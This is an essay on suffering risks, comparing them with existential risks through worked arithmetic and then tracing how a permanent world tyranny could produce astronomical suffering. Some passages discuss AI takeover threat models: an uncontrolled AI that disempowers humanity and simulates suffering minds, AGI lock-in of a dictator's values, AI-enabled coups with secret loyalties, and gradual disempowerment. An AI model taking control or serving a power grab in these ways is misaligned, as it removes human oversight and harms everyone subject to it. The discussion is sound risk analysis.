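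Suffering can become astronomical without life getting worse for anyone. Suppose humanity settles ten billion planets, each with as much suffering as Earth has today, including that of animals. In one year, this galaxy would contain as much suffering as Earth would produce in ten billion years at its present rate, which is twenty times as long as vertebrates have existed. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* makes the same point about disasters, which could harm far more individuals simply because the population is larger. The settled galaxy easily passes the absolute threshold, which the million-year tyranny on Earth did not reach once animals were counted.

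Whether these futures are dystopias depends on who counts as a member of society. The society that runs on suffering programs has about a thousand of them for every citizen. If the programs count as members, it is a slave state and certainly a dystopia. The planets stocked with wildlife are harder to call dystopias, because hardly anyone regards wild animals as members of a society. The galaxy of Earths is a dystopia only if Earth is already one.

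Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) is about a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy cellar. All the citizens know about the child, and most come to accept it, though a few leave. Since nearly everyone in Omelas lives well and freely, the city is not a dystopia in the sense used here, though many readers find it worse than some societies that are. One child's misery is far from astronomical, but if Shulman's civilisation of 10²⁰ star systems kept one such child for every million people, there would be 10²⁴ of them.

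### Baumann's table

Baumann sorts futures by whether they realise an s-risk, an existential risk, both or neither, and gives an example of each:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **X-risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an x-risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

*Uncontrolled AI* belongs in both categories if the AI takes humanity's future away and creates vast numbers of suffering minds. Baumann mentions an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology or predict what humans would do in a conflict. If the simulations were detailed enough, the simulated people might be able to suffer. An AI that killed everyone and created no minds that could feel would belong in the next cell.

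In an *empty universe*, humanity has lost its whole potential, but nobody is there to suffer. The same is true of Bostrom's "Disneyland without children", because its machines have no experiences.

A civilisation with *suffering subroutines* may still achieve everything its citizens hope for. Under this classification, it therefore keeps its potential even though its programs suffer on an astronomical scale.

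A *utopian future* is the best case of a future that realises neither risk, but the same cell also includes a brutal world tyranny that collapses after ten years, provided that humanity recovers. Dystopias are spread over several cells rather than having their own. A permanent version of Huxley's World State would share a cell with the empty universe, and a permanent tyranny that tortured people on an astronomical scale would share one with uncontrolled AI.

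LessWrong's reference page on s-risks has a different table, which divides existential risks by whether humans die out and whether immense suffering follows. In one cell, an AI wipes out humanity and simulates many suffering alien civilisations. In another, it fills the universe with severe suffering without causing human extinction. In the third, it wipes out humanity without creating immense suffering, and in the fourth, it keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth but not making them suffer greatly. All four would go in the top row of Baumann's table. LessWrong's table has no place for a thriving civilisation with suffering subroutines, because the page counts every s-risk as an existential risk.

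### Whether every s-risk is an existential risk

According to LessWrong's page, s-risks meet Bostrom's original definition of existential risk because astronomical suffering would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Daniel likewise calls s-risks the worst existential risks in the title of his talk.

But Daniel adds a qualification in brackets, asking his audience to imagine a universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone might regard this as humanity's full potential if they thought the happiness, or something else of value, outweighed the suffering. On that view, the universe would realise an s-risk without being an existential catastrophe. Daniel says preventing the suffering would be valuable on all plausible moral views, though they might differ on how important it is.

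The definition of s-risk does not settle the question, because neither Daniel's wording nor the similar wording in Sotala and Gloor's (2017) *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* refers to humanity's potential or to how much happiness exists alongside the suffering.

Baumann offers two readings of "potential". If humanity can fulfil its potential while some beings suffer on an astronomical scale, some s-risks are not existential risks, as in his table. But someone might think a cosmic future is valuable only if it contains no severe suffering. If "potential" means the potential for such a utopia, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition.

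Baumann doesn't mention that the stricter reading would make almost every realistic future an existential catastrophe. If a cosmic future has value only when it contains no severe suffering, a single torture chamber in an otherwise perfect galaxy would destroy all of the future's value, and an existential catastrophe would have occurred long before the suffering became astronomical. A more moderate version holds that severe suffering reduces the value of the future in proportion to its amount. But then a small enough share of suffering is not a drastic loss, so some s-risks are again not existential risks. The strict reading also requires dropping the condition that an existential catastrophe be permanent, since a vast amount of suffering could end.

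Michael Aird drew suffering catastrophes and existential catastrophes as overlapping circles. He thinks it is a mistake to treat them as entirely distinct or to treat one as a subset of the other. A stable world tyranny that kept billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations would be both. A desired dystopia might also be both if its citizens filled other planets with suffering animals because they never realised that anything was wrong. But astronomical suffering that leaves most of humanity's potential intact is a suffering catastrophe and not an existential one.

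Aird's diagram has a third circle for global catastrophes, which involve many deaths or great economic damage. A suffering catastrophe can also fall outside this circle, because the suffering of animals or programs need not kill any humans. In a society that depends on programs that suffer, their suffering might even make the economy grow.

Aird warned that the diagram might be inaccurate if a strongly suffering-focused ethics is correct, because anything short of eradicating almost all suffering might then be an existential catastrophe. A reader asked Aird why he had classed a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as a loss of humanity's potential. He replied that even the best possible future could conceivably include such suffering, but that a future with it would probably not be close to the best, so locking it in would prevent humanity from ever coming close. This standard is demanding,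 because many happy futures would fall well short of the best possible one, and few people would call all of them existential catastrophes.

### A universe one quarter full of suffering

Daniel's example can be made precise with a little arithmetic. Suppose that a quarter of the universe full of happiness is worth +1, and a quarter full of suffering is worth −w. The number w combines how intense the suffering is compared with the happiness and how much moral weight suffering deserves. The mixed universe is then worth 3 − w, an entirely happy one is worth 4, and extinction is worth 0. Measured against the happy universe, the fraction of value lost is:

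[4 − (3 − w)] / 4 = (1 + w) / 4

If suffering and happiness count equally, w is 1 and the loss is 50 per cent. The loss reaches 90 per cent when w is 2.6. When w is 3, the suffering cancels the happiness and the universe is as bad as extinction, and at higher weights it is worse than extinction. If existential catastrophe is measured by lost value, with a threshold α of 50 or 90 per cent, people who agree on every fact about this universe could classify it differently because one gives suffering twice as much weight as another.

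The weights have to be much higher if a smaller share of the universe suffers. For a share s, the loss is s × (1 + w), which gives the following results:

| Share of the universe that suffers | w at which the loss is 50% | w at which the loss is 90% | w at which it equals extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| One hundredth | 49 | 89 | 99 |
| One millionth | About 500,000 | About 900,000 | About 1,000,000 |

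The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more extreme example, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. For the loss to reach 50 per cent, one unhappy life would have to count as much as five billion happy ones. Althaus and Gloor therefore have good reason to say that this is not an existential risk, unless severe suffering has lexical priority, meaning that no amount of happiness can make up for it.

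The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that bads such as suffering should get a moderate weight, about 4 to 10 times that of goods such as happiness, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. The estimate appears in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, but it comes from draft work and he doesn't give the derivation. If the suffering and the happiness are equally intense, these weights make Daniel's universe worse than extinction. At a weight of 4, half of the value would already be lost if 10 per cent of the universe suffered, and at a weight of 10, about 4.5 per cent would be enough. So even someone who gives suffering only moderate priority could agree with Daniel's original claim in his own example, but not in the example with 10²⁵ unhappy beings.

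The arithmetic assumes that humanity could have had the entirely happy universe instead. That universe was never available if the happy quarters depend on the work of suffering programs and no painless program could do the same work. If the only alternatives are the mixed universe and extinction, the mixed universe is the best that humanity can achieve when w is less than 3, so choosing it loses nothing. This is the clearest case of Daniel's qualification, because the s-risk is part of humanity's full potential. If w is greater than 3, extinction would be better. The classification would change if an engineer discovered how to make the programs work without pain, because humanity would then be giving up an entirely happy universe by continuing to use the old programs.

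Greaves's preferred definition also compares a future with what people could expect beforehand, which may be much less than the best possible future. Suppose extinction and an entirely happy universe were equally likely, so that the expected value was 2. At a weight of 1, the mixed universe is also worth 2, so making it certain would not reduce expected value.

All these percentages use extinction as a benchmark, which, as Greaves warns, works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. The benchmark causes problems even when extinction would still be a loss. If humanity is certain to create Daniel's universe and w is 2.9, the expected value is only 0.1, so extinction would destroy only 0.1. An event that raised the suffering share from 25 to 25.6 per cent would then remove more than 90 per cent of that value and count as an existential catastrophe, even though it would leave the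 universe looking almost the same.

Some people doubt that extinction would be very bad, because humans harm animals. For them, Greaves sketches a different benchmark, which counts only the value of human lives. Suppose people live happily in three quarters of the universe and are about to fill the last quarter, now empty, with suffering wildlife. The human lives are worth 3, and the wildlife would reduce the total by w. Filling the last quarter is then an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold if w is more than 1.5, and at the 90 per cent threshold if w is more than 2.7. Unlike the extinction benchmark, this one still works when w is above 3. But it does not help people whose doubts come from giving great weight to human suffering.

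### Moral error in a good society

The *Better Futures* essays argue that a civilisation could avoid every obvious disaster and still lose most of its potential value. MacAskill separates "Surviving", the chance that humanity avoids a future of roughly zero value, from "Flourishing", how good the future is if it does. He places s-risks under Flourishing, as something that can happen in a civilisation that has avoided existential catastrophe, whereas Daniel counts astronomical suffering as a kind of existential catastrophe. MacAskill's scheme fits suffering subroutines well, but it is awkward for a permanent world of torture, because the value of such a world is far below zero and nobody would call it a flawed success.

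*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in the series, describes how such losses could happen. It compares each possible future with the "best feasible" one, which humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of the ways they might go. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half that value, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 per cent. Value is measured with gambles, so a future has half the value of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. If the best feasible future is an entirely happy universe, Daniel's mixed universe barely counts as mostly great at a weight of 1, and doesn't count at any higher weight.

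They then imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, and science continues to advance safely. Earth is an "untrammelled natural paradise", and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Untrammelled nature and so little animal suffering might be hard to combine if, as Tomasik thinks, most wild animals die young and painfully. Someone would have to interfere with nature a great deal to prevent their suffering.

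Moorhouse and MacAskill describe moral errors that could remove most of a future's value, even in a society that gave everyone what they wanted and that many people would consider close to ideal. For example, society might treat digital beings as property, and those beings might then suffer or have much worse lives than they could have had. If owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, or if switching one off is as bad as a death, the loss could be enormous even if the beings enjoyed their work.

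Giving digital beings full voting rights also has risks. If they multiplied faster than humans, they would soon control most of society. Almost everything worthwhile might then disappear, according to moral views that give special importance to human values. A society could also misjudge how to balance happiness against suffering. Its leaders might let some suffering continue out of respect for people's autonomy, which would be a grave mistake if suffering should have extremely heavy weight.

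Moorhouse and MacAskill think the world already contains errors of this size. They say the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. If so, the galaxy of ten billion Earths might be worth very little. If the suffering on each planet slightly outweighed the good, settling more planets would make the total worse, even if the people on each planet were glad to be alive.

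To explain how one error could do so much damage, they suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand has a value above about 0.48. A society that scored 0.95 on four factors and 0.01 on its treatment of digital beings would average 0.76 across the five, but its value would be less than 0.01.

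This model can't represent a suffering catastrophe that is worse than extinction. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures of negative value, such as one in which people have spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers excessively. The objection is correct, and allowing negative factors would not fix the model. If a society scored −0.5 for its treatment of animals and −0.5 for its treatment of digital beings, the product would be positive, even though the society treats both badly. Suffering has to be subtracted, as in the formula 3 − w, even if a society's good features are multiplied together.

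Measuring a future as a fraction of the best feasible one also doesn't show whether it contains any suffering. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction even without any of its harm and pain. A happy civilisation with no suffering that filled one tenth of the universe and left the rest empty would be worth 0.4 on the scale used for Daniel's example, or 10 per cent of the maximum. Daniel's mixed universe has the same value when w is 2.6, even though suffering fills a quarter of it.

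### When value has an upper limit

On the view considered so far, the values of different parts of the universe add up, so two happy galaxies are worth twice as much as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss views that put an upper limit on how much value humanity can add to the world. On these views, each further happy galaxy adds less than the one before. If the limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia around a single star might be worth half as much as the best possible future.

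How much some suffering lowers the value of a future depends on when the limit applies. One approach is to total goods and bads *separately*, apply a limit to each total, and then add the results. Suppose that a civilisation settles all of the perhaps 10²² stars humanity could reach, and that it devotes one star system's resources to suffering rather than to something good. If the limits on goods and bads are the same size, that one system reaches half the limit on bads, just as one utopian system reaches half the limit on goods. Even if the goods come as close as possible to their own limit, the total can't be more than half of the maximum, so devoting one part in 10²² of the resources to suffering is enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

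The other approach is to count goods and bads *jointly*, subtracting the bads from the goods and then applying the limit to the result. A little suffering in a vast, happy civilisation then hardly changes the civilisation's overall value.

In Daniel's universe, with w set at 1, the three ways of adding up value give completely different results:

| How value adds up | Value compared with an entirely happy universe | Loss |
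|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 out of 4 | 50% |
| Goods and bads limited separately, with equal limits | Close to 0 | Almost 100% |
| Limit applied to the difference | Close to the maximum | Almost none |

With separate limits, the three happy quarters of the universe are enough to reach the limit on goods and the suffering quarter is enough to reach the limit on bads, so the two cancel. On the joint approach, happiness exceeds suffering by half a universe, which is more than enough to reach the limit.

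Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate counting more natural, and they doubt that there should be any limit on how bad a future can be. Without such a limit, the suffering quarter would make Daniel's universe far worse than extinction, whatever happened in the other three quarters. They also object that under joint counting, a small change in w can completely change the value of a universe. If w were 2.9, the mixed universe would be almost perfect, because happiness would still exceed suffering by a vast amount. If w were 3.1, it would be worse than extinction. This is hard to believe, but giving up joint counting means accepting that one star system of suffering can halve the value of 10²² star systems.

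### Two broad terms

Shulman objected that the absolute threshold for an "s-risk" covers both a future of universal torture and a near-utopia with rare headaches, whereas he considered all existential risks to be "in the same ballpark of importance". In *Longtermism which doesn't care about extinction*, another participant agreed that the criticism was fair but replied that the definition of existential risk is just as frustrating for people who prioritise suffering, because it covers both human extinction and an inescapable dystopia, which they see as enormously different.

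In the same simple model, how far this reply succeeds depends on the weight w given to suffering. A universe full of suffering is worth −4w. Compared with an entirely happy universe, the loss is 4 + 4w, whereas extinction loses 4. The universe of suffering is therefore 1 + w times as great a loss as extinction. At a weight of 1 it is twice as great, and Shulman's "same ballpark" is a reasonable description. At MacAskill's weights it is between five and eleven times as great, and the description fits somewhat less well. At a weight of 1,000 it is 1,001 times as great, and the description is plainly wrong.

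Even at that weight, every existential catastrophe destroys most of the good the future could have contained, whereas a few headaches in a near-utopia are negligible on almost any moral view. The two terms are equally broad only for someone who cares about nothing but suffering. That person sees no loss in painless extinction, so for them "existential risk" covers both the worst possible future and a harmless one.

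Under the relative threshold, the headaches no longer count as an s-risk, but the mixed futures still do. Daniel's universe would probably contain a significant share of all expected suffering, so it would still realise an s-risk. Yet at a weight of 1, it would be worth half as much as a perfect universe, and a classical utilitarian would much prefer it to extinction. Shulman wanted to be able to say that people broadly agree an s-risk would be bad. They can agree that its suffering would be bad, but they would disagree about whether a future containing it would be bad overall.

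Another participant in the discussion wondered why anyone still uses the term "x-risk", given the confusion about where extinction, suffering and lost potential fit in, and asked for finer distinctions. LessWrong's page mentions one, "hyperexistential risk", the risk of "fates worse than death" on an astronomical scale. According to the page, all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, since a universe filled with severe suffering would probably be worse than death. But Daniel's universe contains fates worse than death in one quarter and very good lives in the rest, so whether the term fits depends on whether "fate" refers to what happens to the individuals who suffer or to the universe as a whole.

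## How a tyranny could lead to astronomical suffering

A world tyranny confined to Earth is probably too small to be a suffering catastrophe, at least for anyone who gives animals moderate weight, but it could lead to one. For that to happen, the tyranny's power would normally have to become global, then permanent, and extend to vastly more beings than now live on Earth, and those beings would have to suffer severely. Totalitarian regimes have inflicted severe suffering, but none has ruled the world, lasted for more than a century or governed anyone beyond Earth.

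A tyranny does not need global or permanent power to cause astronomical suffering. A state that ruled one continent and most of the settled planets could cause more suffering than a world government that never left Earth, and Greaves's sadist causes astronomical suffering during a reign that ends. But a regime with global and permanent power would leave almost no one able to stop it.

### Ruling the whole world

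A totalitarian state demands complete subservience from its whole population. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two ways such a state could come to dominate the world. It could conquer or intimidate other countries, or its leaders could take over a government that was already very powerful, such as a future world government.

No conqueror has come close to ruling the whole world. The Mongols ruled about 30 per cent of the world's people, and the British Empire about 25 per cent. Communist regimes governed a third of humanity in the mid-1980s, but they were not a single power, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their shared border in 1969. Joseph Goebbels wrote in May 1943 that whoever dominated Europe would lead the world, but Germany lost Europe within two years. In a passage quoted in an earlier edition of 80,000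 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord doubts that Hitler or Stalin aimed to control the entire world or had the means to make their regimes last.

Other states with comparable weapons stopped these conquests, so a large technological lead could remove that obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, a state with far better AI than its rivals might coordinate armies, disable enemy equipment and develop new weapons so quickly that it could win by threats alone. The rivals might still catch up or form an alliance in time. Some also have nuclear weapons, which would make conquest ruinous unless the leading state could disable them.

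In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan is more worried about a world government that countries form voluntarily. Fascists and communists both persuaded people that a grave danger called for great sacrifices and total control. Caplan fears that people who dread climate change or pandemics could make the same mistake on a global scale. He repeats his warning that "unification itself is the greater threat" in a post for the economics website Econlib (2008). The career advisers at 80,000 Hours agree that tyrants could capture global institutions, but think that humanity may need strong institutions to deal with global dangers. They are unsure how to balance that need against the risk of tyranny.

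When Caplan published extracts from a draft on Econlib (2005), one reader objected that a carefully planned world democracy would be hard to subvert, because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. Another replied that governments already disregard their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. A world government without foreign enemies might be less likely to become a tyranny, but if it did, the lack of foreign refuges would make the tyranny harder to end.

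### Why totalitarian regimes have been short-lived

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century lasted from a few years to a few decades:

| Regime | Reach | Duration | What ended or softened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge | Cambodia | 4 years | Military defeat |
| Nazi Germany | Most of continental Europe | 12 years | Military defeat |
| China under Mao | About a fifth of humanity | 27 years | Deng Xiaoping's reforms after Mao's death |
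| Soviet Union | Northern Asia and much of eastern Europe | About 70 years | Milder rule after Stalin's death, then collapse under Gorbachev |
| North Korea | About 0.3 per cent of humanity | Since 1948 | Nothing so far |

Caplan asks whether past totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. If later totalitarians could learn from their predecessors' mistakes, the fact that past regimes ended quickly is only weak evidence that future ones would.

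Caplan thinks that totalitarian regimes that escape military defeat have mainly failed when power passed to a new leader. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his argument, the new leaders knew how much better life was in freer countries, which gave them a model and a motive for change. A ruler could try to prevent this by isolating potential successors from the outside world, but a state whose elite knows nothing of foreign science and industry falls dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals, and its officials would have no freer countries to envy.

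In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a reader in Caplan's book club on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* suggests that successors also tend to be milder because a dictator eliminates everyone almost as ruthless as himself, leaving only less brutal people to succeed him. North Korea might be an exception because a dictator can trust his own son and train him to be equally brutal, though another participant questions whether a family dynasty selects for effective brutality. If purges soften a regime, a world government would still have a succession problem, since its rulers would probably purge their rivals too.

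Technology might solve that problem in several ways. The simplest is to keep the ruler alive indefinitely. Chinese emperors drank elixirs of immortality, and Kim Il-sung spent public money on longevity research and received transfusions of young people's blood. Another is genetic screening. In Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quotes a passage from his chapter about a regime that bars people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking from its ruling party. A more ambitious regime might breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. Genes only partly determine political attitudes, so some sceptics would get through, but Caplan thinks that after a while very few would reach the top. As a safeguard, he proposes letting parents, rather than governments, decide how to use the technology.

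### Surveillance as a source of durability

Regimes also fall because their subjects resist, and surveillance makes resistance harder to organise. Automated monitoring could detect a conspiracy when it had only two members. A regime could also use reliable lie detectors to exclude anyone who did not believe in its ideology from the army and the government. But mobile phones and encryption help opponents to organise, and Ord thinks the balance could still move towards freedom.

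Surveillance can keep a regime in power without causing its subjects severe suffering, and the Stasi's quiet methods suggest that it can replace some of the violence. According to *The totalitarian threat*, over 100 million civilians died at the hands of totalitarian governments in the twentieth century, but only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to retain power. Most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. People would not change without credible threats of harsh punishment, and governments made their threats credible mainly by carrying them out on a massive scale.

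Closer surveillance could reduce the need for such punishments. If a government catches one dissident in twenty and imprisons those it catches for twenty years, a potential dissident faces an average of one year in prison. A government that catches every dissident can achieve the same average with one-year sentences. It would hold just as many prisoners if the same number of people dissented, but fewer probably would, because most people are more easily deterred by certain punishment than by a small chance of a harsher one. A regime that only wants to stay in power might therefore become both more durable and less violent, unless its rulers, like North Korea's, use the surveillance to punish more people.

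### Lock-in through advanced AI

An AI system could also solve the succession problem by carrying out a dictator's wishes after his death. The fullest account is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that engineers will eventually build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work humans can, and that its builders can give it the goals they want. They argue that such AI could preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that competently pursue them for millions, or even trillions, of years.

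Values change in human institutions because people die, reinterpret the founders' words or lose interest. Computers can preserve information much more exactly. Suppose an AI system stores three copies of its goals and, at each check, any given bit in a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of having changed. If the system restores each bit to the value that at least two copies share, it gets a given bit wrong only when at least two copies are wrong at once, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 10¹⁷. These figures assume that errors occur independently, so they don't apply if a saboteur alters every copy in the same way.

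Preserving a goal exactly does not settle how to apply it. A dictator's instructions might not say what to do about a technology that nobody had imagined in his lifetime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could store digital minds with the founders' values, reset them whenever their values drifted and consult them about new problems. This would require a way to copy the dictator's mind digitally or to build AI that understands his values as well as a copy would.

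Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, had earlier listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied on informal notes by Riedel. The later report fills in much of the technical argument, but it is mainly about what would be feasible. An institution that could preserve tyranny for a million years could also preserve a free constitution, so whether the result contained much suffering would depend on which values it preserved.

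Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to obey. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group gain power by replacing these people. They warn of AI systems that are loyal only to a head of state or company, of secret loyalties that developers might build into military systems, and of a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They focus on how such a group might seize a country and how to stop it, so their argument is relevant to global and permanent power but hardly at all to suffering.

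In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without a coup. Governments look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service, and would depend on them less if AI did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, which they consider an existential catastrophe. People might end up poor and powerless, or live comfortably on what the machines provided, so this scenario too could involve a great loss without astronomical suffering.

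### Caplan's estimate and what it measures

Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years at 5 per cent. He says openly that this involves guesswork. It rests on his reading of twentieth-century history, and he gives no formula from which another researcher could derive the same number. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours quotes how the estimate changes under four different conditions:

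| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

In Caplan's estimates, political unification affects the chance of a thousand-year tyranny far more than genetic screening does. Part of this difference is true by definition, since a world government could hardly form without reducing the number of independent countries. Caplan puts the chance of such a tyranny at 25 per cent if the world unites and 5 per cent overall, which implies that the chance of unification is at most 20 per cent. Even in a united world, he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that no thousand-year tyranny will arise.

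The 80,000 Hours profile roughly estimates the risk for about the next century. It puts the chance that technology will make permanent rule possible at 25 per cent, the chance that some leader or group will then try to achieve it at 25 per cent, and the chance that the attempt will succeed at 5 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. This is much lower than Caplan's estimate, but the two cover different periods. A risk of 0.3 per cent in each of ten centuries adds up to about 3 per cent. The risk may change over time, though, and anyone who expects AI to advance quickly would raise the first figure for this century.

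Neither estimate is for an s-risk. Caplan's thousand-year regime might rule no more than ten billion people at a time, and their suffering would not be astronomical by a standard that counts animal suffering. An earlier edition of the 80,000 Hours profile described his 5 per cent as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, a much stronger claim than he made. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over a totalitarian future, and that readers who feared for their own lives because of his chapter were taking him too seriously.

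### From one planet to vastly more beings

A permanent world tyranny would need an enormous number of victims beyond its human subjects to produce astronomical suffering within a thousand years. Past suffering on Earth equals 5 × 10¹⁸ person-years under the regime, using the earlier low estimate for wild vertebrates and weighting each of their years at a thousandth. To produce a hundred times that much in a thousand years, the regime would need 5 × 10¹⁷ victims at any one time, or 50 million for each of its ten billion human subjects. If the victims were digital minds that ran a thousand times faster than human brains, it would need 50,000 for each human subject.

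No past regime could have caused astronomical suffering, because none could create a population at will. If digital minds are possible, a government that had them could make as many copies as its computers could run. According to an 80,000 Hours profile, it might deny these minds rights and use them for national goals, which the profile calls "digital totalitarianism". An earlier edition of the profile adds that simulated beings may be easier to rule than humans, because the regime could reset a simulation to a moment before it lost control.

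Space settlement could further increase the number of victims, but it would also make them harder to rule. A radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a revolt on the far side would be over long before news of it reached Earth. Human governors might begin to pursue their own interests after a few generations, so a galactic tyranny would probably need something like the AI institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, with a copy of the AI on every ship.

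A world government would have no foreign rivals, but distant space colonies could become new ones. A tyrant who cared mainly about staying in power would therefore have good reason to keep everyone on Earth. The result could be both a dystopia and an existential catastrophe, but the size of the planet would limit the amount of suffering unless the regime created digital minds there. A tyrant who feared alien rivals, or whose ideology called for expansion, might settle space anyway.

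A free civilisation could also fill planets with suffering animals or run its economy on suffering programs. But if people in a free society discovered that the programs could feel, they could publish the evidence and campaign for a ban. Under a permanent tyranny, they could do this only if the rulers allowed it.

### Malevolent leaders

Whether so many beings would suffer severely depends partly on who was in charge. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines rulers who have four personality traits to an unusually high degree. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends, narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, psychopaths feel little empathy or guilt, and sadists enjoy causing pain. Psychologists find that these traits tend to occur together. Most people have some of them to a slight degree, but few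 would enjoy watching torture or would kill a former friend to secure their position.

Hitler, Stalin and Mao apparently had such extreme traits. On Hitler's orders, executioners used piano wire to hang some of the men who had tried to kill him in 1944, and filmed their deaths. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler had the film shown again and again. Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with these traits may be especially likely to gain power, because narcissists and Machiavellians often want it badly and are good at manipulating others to get it.

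They argue that permanent rule by a malevolent world dictator would be both an existential risk and a significant s-risk, because it would prevent any better future and nobody would be left to restrain the dictator's sadism. Advanced technology might also let him cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Their evidence comes from much smaller cases, and they acknowledge its limits. Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the worst atrocities better than personality does. They reply that rulers who came to power in autocratic systems could behave very differently. Gorbachev, for example, inherited much of Stalin's system but used his power to loosen it.

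The pleasure a ruler can take in cruelty is limited. If he enjoys watching executions, he can watch only a few of them, and the billionth victim is unlikely to add to his pleasure. His cruelty would become astronomical only if he wanted to maximise suffering itself, or built a system that continued to inflict it without him. Most sadists probably want neither, but a single founder who wanted either could be enough if his regime lasted for millions of years.

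Keeping malevolent people out of power could prevent this, but they are hard to identify. Althaus and Baumann note that one of the most common tests for psychopathy measures impulsiveness and angry outbursts as well as cruelty, grandiosity and lack of guilt. Impulsive people are more likely to get caught, so researchers have mostly studied them in prisons. A cruel person with excellent self-control may never see a psychiatrist or a judge, and can also lie on a questionnaire, so Althaus and Baumann want tests that people cannot manipulate.

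### Fanaticism

A ruler who takes no pleasure in pain might still inflict it out of conviction. Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* describes regimes with an official ideology meant to govern every part of life. Much of their violence came from trying to make people fit that ideology. Some people, such as those born aristocrats, could not fit it whatever they did, and the regimes put them in special prisons or killed them.

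Fanaticism may be the more dangerous motive when the number of potential victims is very large, because someone acting on principle has no natural point at which to feel satisfied. Several religious traditions have taught that some wrongdoers deserve eternal torment. A ruler who believed this and controlled digital minds could try to inflict it, and might feel obliged to punish every offender, not only those who had angered him. He could still be kind to his family and score normally on a test for sadism.

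Malevolence and fanaticism overlap. According to Althaus and Baumann, people with the dark traits are more likely to support political violence and extremist causes, and a malevolent leader can use an ideology to recruit followers who are not malevolent themselves. A fanatical movement could also outlive its founder, which would help with succession. But such a regime could become less violent if it could breed or design people who accepted the ideology from birth, as in Caplan's test-tube example, because it would have no dissenters left to terrorise. The technology that made its power permanent might then make its society less like Orwell's and more like Huxley's.

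### Suffering without cruelty

Deliberate cruelty is only one possible source of astronomical suffering. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of s-risk. *Agential* s-risks involve agents who deliberately cause suffering, as a sadist or a fanatic might. *Incidental* s-risks are unintended side effects, such as suffering in the subroutines that a flourishing civilisation runs. *Natural* s-risks come from natural processes, such as the hunger, disease and predation that most wild animals face.

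A tyranny could cause incidental suffering through indifference alone. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Guards and officials beat many people to death, but most victims starved because the government took too much grain and punished those who reported shortages. Mao did not need them to starve to increase steel production. In a future tyranny, officials with the same priorities might run trillions of digital workers that suffered, because nobody dared to report it or because workers that did not suffer cost slightly more.

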